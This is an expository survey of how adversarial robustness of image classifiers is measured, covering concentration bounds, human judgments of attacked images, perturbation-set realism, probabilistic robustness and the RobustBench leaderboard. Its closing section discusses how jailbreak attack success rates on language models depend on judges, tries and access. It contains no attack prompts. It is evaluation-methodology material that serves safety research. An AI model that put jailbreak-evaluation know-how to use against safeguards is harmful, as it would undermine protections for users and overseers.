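Suppose that all but 0.5% of points lie within b of any set with at least half of the probability, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of points. If less than half of the probability were within b of an error, the points farther than b from every error would have more than half. All but 0.5% of points would then lie within b of that set. This is impossible, because none of the errors do and they make up 1% of points. So at least half of the probability is within b of an error. Applying the assumption again to the set of points within b of an error shows that 99.5% of the probability is within 2b of an error.

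For any distribution with n independent features, b is of order √n when we measure distance by the number of features changed. The argument gives worse constants than the isoperimetric inequalities, but we can use it without knowing the best shape for an error region.

### Are images concentrated?

Images differ from random bits or points on a sphere because neighbouring pixels depend on one another and images vary much more in some directions than in others. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that provable bounds of this kind don't cover image distributions, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether images are concentrated.

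Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by constructing a set of errors by hand. They cut off 1% of the images along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average L2 distance to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the nearest error of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate. A set cut off along a direction with little variation contained only 0.01% of the images, but the average distance to it was 0.084. On MNIST, then, the average distance depends far more on where the errors are than on how many there are, and the ordinary network was far from any limit set by its error rate.

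In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched systematically for sets of this kind. For L-infinity limits, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error set. For L2 limits, they built the error set from balls. They then measured what fraction of test images lay in the set and what fraction lay within ε of it.

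| Dataset and limit | Network's clean error | Network's attack error | Share in the set | Share within ε of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The L-infinity rows use Mądry and colleagues' networks. On CIFAR-10, the set contains slightly more images than the network misclassifies without an attack, but the share of images within the allowed perturbation of the set is far below the network's error under attack, which is almost 53%. Concentration therefore can't explain that error.

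Mahloujifar and colleagues take the small gap in the first row to mean that the MNIST network is close to the limit. This gap is weaker evidence, because a better search might find a set with a smaller reach. Ignoring sampling error, each figure in the last column is only an upper bound on the limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) proposes a different family of sets for the search.

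Newer networks have less room for improvement. With a smaller target, the same search on CIFAR-10 found a set containing 5.9% of test images, with 18.1% of test images within 8/255 of it. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has a clean error of 6.3% and an attack error of 26.3%. That attack error is about 8 points above the 18.1% found by the search, although the true limit could be lower.

Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that even if a robust set of errors exists, learning a classifier with exactly those errors may be very difficult or infeasible. The set may also be unlike the mistakes that classifiers make. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the search for such sets using a measure of how uncertain the images' labels are.

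### Minimum risk on real datasets

The pairing formula doesn't depend on a classifier's clean error, so it can give a positive lower limit on adversarial risk even when perfect clean accuracy is possible. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) emphasizes this difference from earlier results and computes the best attack by matching points in a graph.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each class and measured the distance from each image in one class to each image in the other. They then used a standard algorithm to pair as many images as possible across the two classes at distances of up to 2ε. Under L-infinity limits, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were uninteresting. Under L2 limits, the lowest possible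 risk was positive for large enough ε. Robustly trained networks had a higher risk than this minimum, and the gap grew with ε.

The comparison suggests that class overlap does not explain why CIFAR-10 is hard. Its two classes were further apart than those of the other datasets, in that an adversary needed a much larger L2 limit to reduce every classifier to guessing. Yet robust training stopped working at a limit of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

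However, the calculation gives the lowest risk only for 4,000 particular images. On average, this is lower than the lowest risk for the whole population, because a larger sample would contain more close pairs. Mahloujifar and colleagues similarly criticize the study for not establishing how its result for the sample relates to the underlying distribution. A calculated minimum of zero therefore doesn't prove that a classifier could reach zero risk on new images.

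### Attacked images that people misread

If an attacked image no longer looks like its original class, a classifier that labels images as people do will be marked wrong on it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of their attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels. To get this estimate, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network, and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions.

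The estimate assumes that people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46%. The researchers also judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. An image was invalid if no person identified its original class with high confidence and at most one of four raters (the three people and GPT-4) chose that class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The others showed no clear object.

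*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes another example, in which an attack changed two images by at most 8/255, turning a house into a road and the sea into a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the attacked model. This shows that such changes can mislead people, but two images and a restricted choice are not enough to show how often they do.

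The human score of about 90% on CIFAR-10 is limited evidence of a ceiling for all classifiers, because it comes from three raters and from images made to fool one network. Attacks aimed directly at people might fool them more often, and attacks on another network would produce different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were easier to fool with images made by attacking robust networks than with images made by attacking ordinary ones. However, they also predict by extrapolation that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and ideal training data.

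The human results also set a limit only for classifiers that agree with people. A classifier that answered like the average rater would get at least 9.5% of these attacked images wrong, measured against the original labels. Another classifier could get fewer wrong by keeping the original label even when the picture looks like something else, as the certified MNIST network in Tramèr and colleagues' study did. Such a classifier can exist for the available images at 8/255 because their classes are far enough apart.

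Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Removing them raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. But they looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong, so the correction could only raise its score. A fair comparison between networks would also have to check the attacked images that each network got right.

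## What a robustness score says about real use

Even an exact value of R(ε) would describe only one kind of adversary, who receives a random input, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the classifier then gets it wrong. There is a separate dispute, mostly about the perturbation set, over whether this value predicts how a system will perform against real attackers or in bad weather.

### Choosing the set of allowed changes

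Ideally, the set of allowed inputs would contain everything an attacker could submit that doesn't change the right answer. Nobody can write down such a set for photographs, because it depends on what people see. The norm ball is a substitute with one major practical advantage: the original label can be used for every changed version. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

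Most evaluators take their radius from earlier work. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard, uses the established L-infinity radii of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet.

A ball this small omits many changes that a person would barely notice. Take a picture of a digit 1, drawn as a vertical bar 20 pixels tall, and shift it sideways by one pixel. One column of 20 pixels goes from full ink to blank, and another from blank to full ink. The change has an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √40, or about 6.3, while common limits for such images are 0.3 and 1.5. Small rotations also exceed these limits, as does a sticker that covers a corner of the picture. New inputs, such as an advertisement that a spammer designs from scratch, have no original to measure a distance from.

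Enlarging the ball doesn't solve this, because a larger ball also includes changes that alter the correct answer. Even at a limit of 0.3, people relabelled some digits. Gilmer and colleagues showed the problem on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.3. They changed only background pixels away from the digit. Anyone could still read the digits, but the network got every one wrong. The changes were so large that, in any of the usual norms, a ball big enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

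A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the network, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

Xia and colleagues divide the evaluation gap into three parts, one of which is the mismatch between the ball and human perception. They point out that this mismatch can reach its maximum possible size. In their two-class example, no input's ball contains an error, but every input has an error among the images that look the same to people. They therefore recommend testing several kinds of change.

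### Who would attack this way?

Gilmer and colleagues wanted to know which real attackers face the restrictions that defence papers assume. They sorted attackers by which inputs they may submit and looked for a plausible example of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Anything | A face or mask that unlocks a stolen phone |
| Anything with certain content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
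| Anything that seems ordinary to a person | An innocent-sounding recording that gives a voice assistant a command |
| A changed version of a given input, with its content intact | An illegal stream of a boxing match that gets past a copyright filter |
| A changed version that nobody can tell from the original | None found |

The last row is the closest match to the small norm balls used in more than fifty defence papers. Attackers might well benefit from being hard to notice, for example by going undetected for longer. But the researchers found no system where the change had to be invisible for an attack to work. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match are happy to put up with a cropped picture.

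The usual motivating examples were also unconvincing. Defence papers often mention a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker. Another example was a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. The bank will reverse the payment once an employee looks at the image, so an ordinary forgery that also fools the employee is more useful to the attacker.

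Their most awkward objection to the defence papers is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unchanged inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. In the model tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software, an ordinary network has a clean error of 5.2% on CIFAR-10, and the original TRADES network has a clean error of 15.1%. An attacker therefore needs about 19 random images, on average, to find a mistake by the ordinary network and about seven for the TRADES network, so the defence makes the classifier less secure against this attack.

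Gilmer and colleagues object to papers that claim a security benefit without describing anyone who would attack in the assumed way. They exempt earlier work on spam and malware that started from real attacks, and they allow that someone may yet find a realistic case of an attacker using small changes.

### Replies in defence of the ball

In the same paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his coauthors about the test set attack. He argues that security depends not only on how many errors exist, but also on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. The gradient sign attack tries a single point per image, which has no volume, yet on most undefended models that point is very likely to be an error. Random test images, by contrast, may not resemble the inputs that a deployed system receives.

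Goodfellow suggests weighing clean error against attack error by how often an adversary is present. Suppose that a share q of inputs comes from an adversary who uses the whole ball. The overall error is then

(1 − q) × clean error + q × attack error.

If a fraction q of inputs are attacked, a robust network has lower overall error than a standard one when q/(1 − q) exceeds its increase in error on clean inputs divided by its reduction in error on attacked inputs. The RobustBench tables give the numbers needed for this comparison on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

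| Network | Clean error | Attack error | Better than the ordinary network if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 100% | – |
| TRADES, 2019 | 15.1% | 46.9% | 15.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3% | 26.3% | 1.5% |

By this measure, the case for robust training has become much stronger since 2018. In 2019, an operator had to expect almost one input in six to be an attack before TRADES was worth the lost accuracy. For the 2024 network, one in 68 is enough. The comparison somewhat overstates the 2024 network's advantage, since it is much larger than the ordinary network, and an ordinary network of the same size might make fewer clean errors. The comparison also assumes that attackers stay inside the ball, which is disputed.

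Croce and colleagues defend the ball as a minimal test and call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. If a real attacker could submit every point in the ball, and none of these points changes the right answer, then the risk over the ball is at most the risk over everything the attacker could submit. An attack error of 50% inside the ball therefore means that at least half of all inputs are vulnerable to the real attacker. But an attack error of 0% leaves the attacker's options outside the ball untested.

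The argument weakens if the ball contains images that people would label differently from the original, as it does on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, because some of the model's apparent failures are then correct answers. The argument is also about which errors exist, and an attacker without access to the model may not find them.

The ball also has a scientific use that doesn't depend on attackers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem with rules simple enough to make evaluation easy, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. A network that changes its answer after an invisible change has not learned what people see in the picture, which is worth knowing even if nobody exploits it. Gilmer and colleagues accept this motive and would like more papers to state it. But evaluation had not turned out to be easy, and they observe that the best solutions so far had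 trained on the metric itself and seemed not to carry over to other kinds of attack.

They propose instead to test on families of transformations that the network did not see in training. This measures an error rate by sampling, so it avoids the search for a maximum and the cycle of broken defences. They acknowledge that random changes affect a network less than deliberate ones do.

### Counting how much of the ball is wrong

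Probabilistic robustness takes the sampling idea further. For an input x with label y, it is the probability that the classifier still gives the right answer after a random change δ:

PR(x) = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y ].

The definition of PR(x) requires a distribution for δ as well as a limit on its size, for example uniform noise of up to ε on every pixel. One minus PR(x) is the chance that a random allowed change causes an error. Adversarial risk records only whether this chance is above zero, except that it also counts isolated errors that random noise has zero chance of producing.

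Suppose that one millionth of the ball around an image is wrong. The image counts fully towards the adversarial risk, while its probabilistic robustness is 99.9999%. Someone who tries 10,000 independent random changes finds an error with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If a network misclassifies one in a million points in the ball of allowed perturbations around an input, a tester sampling at random would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of finding an error. If 10,000 trials find no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the network misclassifies less than 0.03% of the ball, a limit 300 times the true share. A gradient attack might find an error in a few dozen steps, or might never find one.

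Which number matters depends on whether the changes to the input are random or chosen by an attacker. If a camera's noise is uniform and independent between frames, it would trigger the error about once in a million frames, or every nine hours at 30 frames per second. That may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs. But the error's small share of the ball does not by itself protect against an attacker who can search the ball.

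*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that many applications only need to keep the risk of an error below an acceptable level, so the probabilistic measure is often the more practical one. Robey's thesis presents this measure as a balance between average and worst-case performance. The measure suits engineers who have to manage faults and natural variation, provided they can describe the variation.

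### What PRBench measured

PRBench compares 13 training methods by both standards. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models, covering ten architectures and seven datasets, and tested them with four attacks and with random changes of several sizes and distributions. The table gives their results for a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the average PR(x) under uniform noise, counting only test images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

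| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| Hybrid of the two aims | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

The second row shows the contrast in a real network. Noise of up to 0.03 (close to 8/255) almost never changes a correct answer, yet AutoAttack finds an error for every image. Training on attacks raised both kinds of robustness. Based on results like these, Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness alone.

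That conclusion depends on leaving out the images that each network gets wrong from the start. Excluding them is reasonable, because a network that sticks to a wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense, but it also hides the loss of clean accuracy. Multiplying the columns gives the probability that a network is right both before and after the noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this is 93.3% for the noise-trained network and 83.5% for the one trained on attacks. At 0.12 the order reverses, with 66.4% for the noise-trained network and 79.5% for the attack-trained one. An engineer who expects only slight noise should therefore prefer the noise-trained network, or even the ordinary one, which scores 92.6% at 0.03.

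The type of noise also matters. At the 0.12 setting, switching from uniform to Gaussian noise lowered the noise-trained network's figure from 70.5% to 49.3%, but the attack-trained network's only from 94.9% to 91.5%. Training on attacks seems to protect better against noise that the designers did not foresee.

PRBench also shows that a worst-case score can depend on the choice of attack. A network trained on the most harmful of several random changes had a robust accuracy of 33% against 20-step PGD, but 0% against a 20-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss. An evaluator who ran only the first attack would have credited the network with robustness to both random and worst-case changes.

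### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks networks by their robust accuracy at a fixed limit, against an attacker who knows everything about the network. Croce and colleagues accept a network only if

- its gradients are generally not zero;
- it always gives the same output for the same input;
- it does not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image.

The rules exclude the designs on which standard attacks most often fail. They also exclude some potentially robust designs, such as certain randomized ones, and the organizers admit that this may bias the leaderboard. Each entry needs a public paper, and normally a copy of the trained network, so that the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower score.

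AutoAttack raises a warning if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The network listed earlier as CIFAR-10 defence B prompted this rule. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered that to 7.4%.

These are the leading scores in the model tables of Croce and colleagues.

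| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Year of the leading paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 2023 |

The score rose by about seven points in three years, from an initial 66.56% in 2021. The newest entries in these tables are from 2024, so the tables may leave out later improvements.

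The tables make it hard to judge how much robustness reduces clean accuracy. The ImageNet leader has a higher clean accuracy than the 76.52% of the ordinary network at the bottom of its table, but that network is a ResNet-50, a much older and smaller design. The CIFAR-100 table has no ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (2026), which adds ordinary networks to the leaderboard's entries for comparison, reports that the most recent robust models have come closer to ordinary accuracy but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

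### Do the rankings carry over?

Rankings can change with ε even within one norm, as the crossing risk curves showed, and they can reverse when the norm changes. Scionis and colleagues tested each combination of network and norm on the same 1,000 images. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks illustrate the effect of changing the norm. The figures are the lowest robust accuracies that either AutoAttack or their own attacks found.

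| Network | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L-infinity changes | 66.5% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Trained against L1 changes | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |

The first network leads by 31 points under L-infinity but trails by 44 under L1. A buyer who saw only the L-infinity scores would choose a network that fails on more than 90% of images when the attacker concentrates the change on fewer pixels. Rankings varied less across norms on ImageNet, where the same three networks were among the top four under all four norms tested. But all three came from one research group, so they may share some other advantage.

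The evidence on natural corruptions is more favourable on average. CIFAR-10-C is a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with fog, blur, noise and other disturbances added at five levels of severity. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy also tended to classify these images more accurately. An ordinary network classified 73.5% of them correctly, and one trained against L-infinity attacks classified 82.8% correctly. Networks designed to handle corruptions reached up to 92.8%.

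But some of the results behind the average are bad. On 1,000 images with the thickest fog, Croce and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.4% for the ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Choosing by leaderboard rank would have led to a worse network for a car that has to drive in fog.

Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher clean and robust accuracy on two other datasets with the same ten classes, one a newly collected test set and the other drawn partly from a different source of images. This is good evidence that the scores are not specific to one set of test images, but weaker evidence that robustness itself helps on new data. Networks with high robust accuracy often had high clean accuracy too, and both could come from better training or more data.

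A single robustness score doesn't show which inputs fail or how far to trust the network's confidence. Under L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer. Robust networks also tended to be underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, although a simple rescaling removed much of the difference. Croce and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment.

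### Attack success rates for language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it should refuse. Researchers choose a list of forbidden requests, run an attack on each, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. The realism objection is weaker here because anyone can type anything into a chatbot, which puts the attacker in the top row of Gilmer and colleagues' table. But the prompts aren't restricted to a ball around an original input, so there is no ε and no original label to check an answer against, and a person or program has to judge whether each answer is harmful.

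Robey's thesis includes JailbreakBench, a benchmark that fixes several of these choices. It has 100 forbidden behaviours in ten categories and uses one language model, Llama-3-70B, as the judge for every attack. It reports the average number of queries and tokens next to each success rate. The thesis also compares six possible judges on 100 prompts and answers, measuring their agreement with the majority vote of three human experts, their false positives and their false negatives.

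The two kinds of judging error can change a success rate a lot. Suppose that 10 out of 100 answers are truly harmful. A judge that misjudges 10% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones counts, on average, 9 + 9 = 18 successes. A stricter judge that misses 20% of the harmful answers but flags only 2% of the harmless ones counts 8 + 1.8, or about 10. The attack looks almost twice as strong under the first judge, though the answers are the same. For an image attack, every error found is real, so the attack error is a lower bound on the risk. A judge's false positives break this guarantee, so the success rate can be higher than the true risk.

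The success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 64%. If instead the attack always works on 2% of the requests and never on the others, the rate is still 2% after 50 tries. Both attacks have the same one-try rate, so that rate alone is not enough to calculate the 50-try rate. In one comparison in Robey's thesis, an attack runs 30 parallel searches of three rounds each, which allows up to 90 tries per request. Comparing its result with that of a single-try attack would be unfair.

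Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an attack never obtains a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones and the attack stops at the first flag. With up to 50 tries, the reported success rate would be about 64% (1 − 0.98^50) if the judge's errors are independent. People should therefore check a sample of the answers the judge counted as successes, especially if the attack uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search.

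Studies also differ in the inputs and access they allow an attacker. One attack in the thesis needs the model's internal weights, so Robey could report direct results for it on only two open models, while other attacks also ran on closed models. Averaging each attack's success rate over the models it can run on would compare results from different sets of models. The thesis also tests attacks on models with added defences, such as a filter that looks for unusual text, and reports how far the success rates drop. Each success rate applies to the whole system tested, including its filters and hidden instructions.

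In recent work on image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues corrected for images that were misclassified before any change. A similar correction applies to language models, because a model may answer some forbidden requests when a user simply asks. Counting these answers as successes credits the attack with failures that were there already. Scionis and colleagues, also working on image classifiers, compare attacks at several query budgets instead of one. For a language model, this would mean plotting the success rate against the number of tries.

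Before comparing two success rates, then, one has to check that the studies used

- the same requests, with the same treatment of those the model answers without an attack;
- the same version of the model, with the same filters, instructions and randomness settings;
- the same rules on what the attacker may see and change;
- the same judge, with known error rates;
- the same number of tries per request, and the same rule for combining them.

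Even then, small differences may be due to chance. With 100 requests drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality gives each rate a margin of about 14 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence. The requests in a benchmark are not a random sample of what attackers want, so the margin doesn't account for differences between the benchmark and real misuse.

Two attacks can sometimes be compared even when they had different numbers of tries, because more tries can only add successes. If one attack succeeds on 40 requests with ten tries each, and another succeeds on 30 from the same list with a hundred tries each, the first is stronger on that list at either budget. This assumes that everything else matches and the judge is reliable. If the attack with a hundred tries has the higher success rate, it is unclear which is stronger until both are run with the same number of tries.
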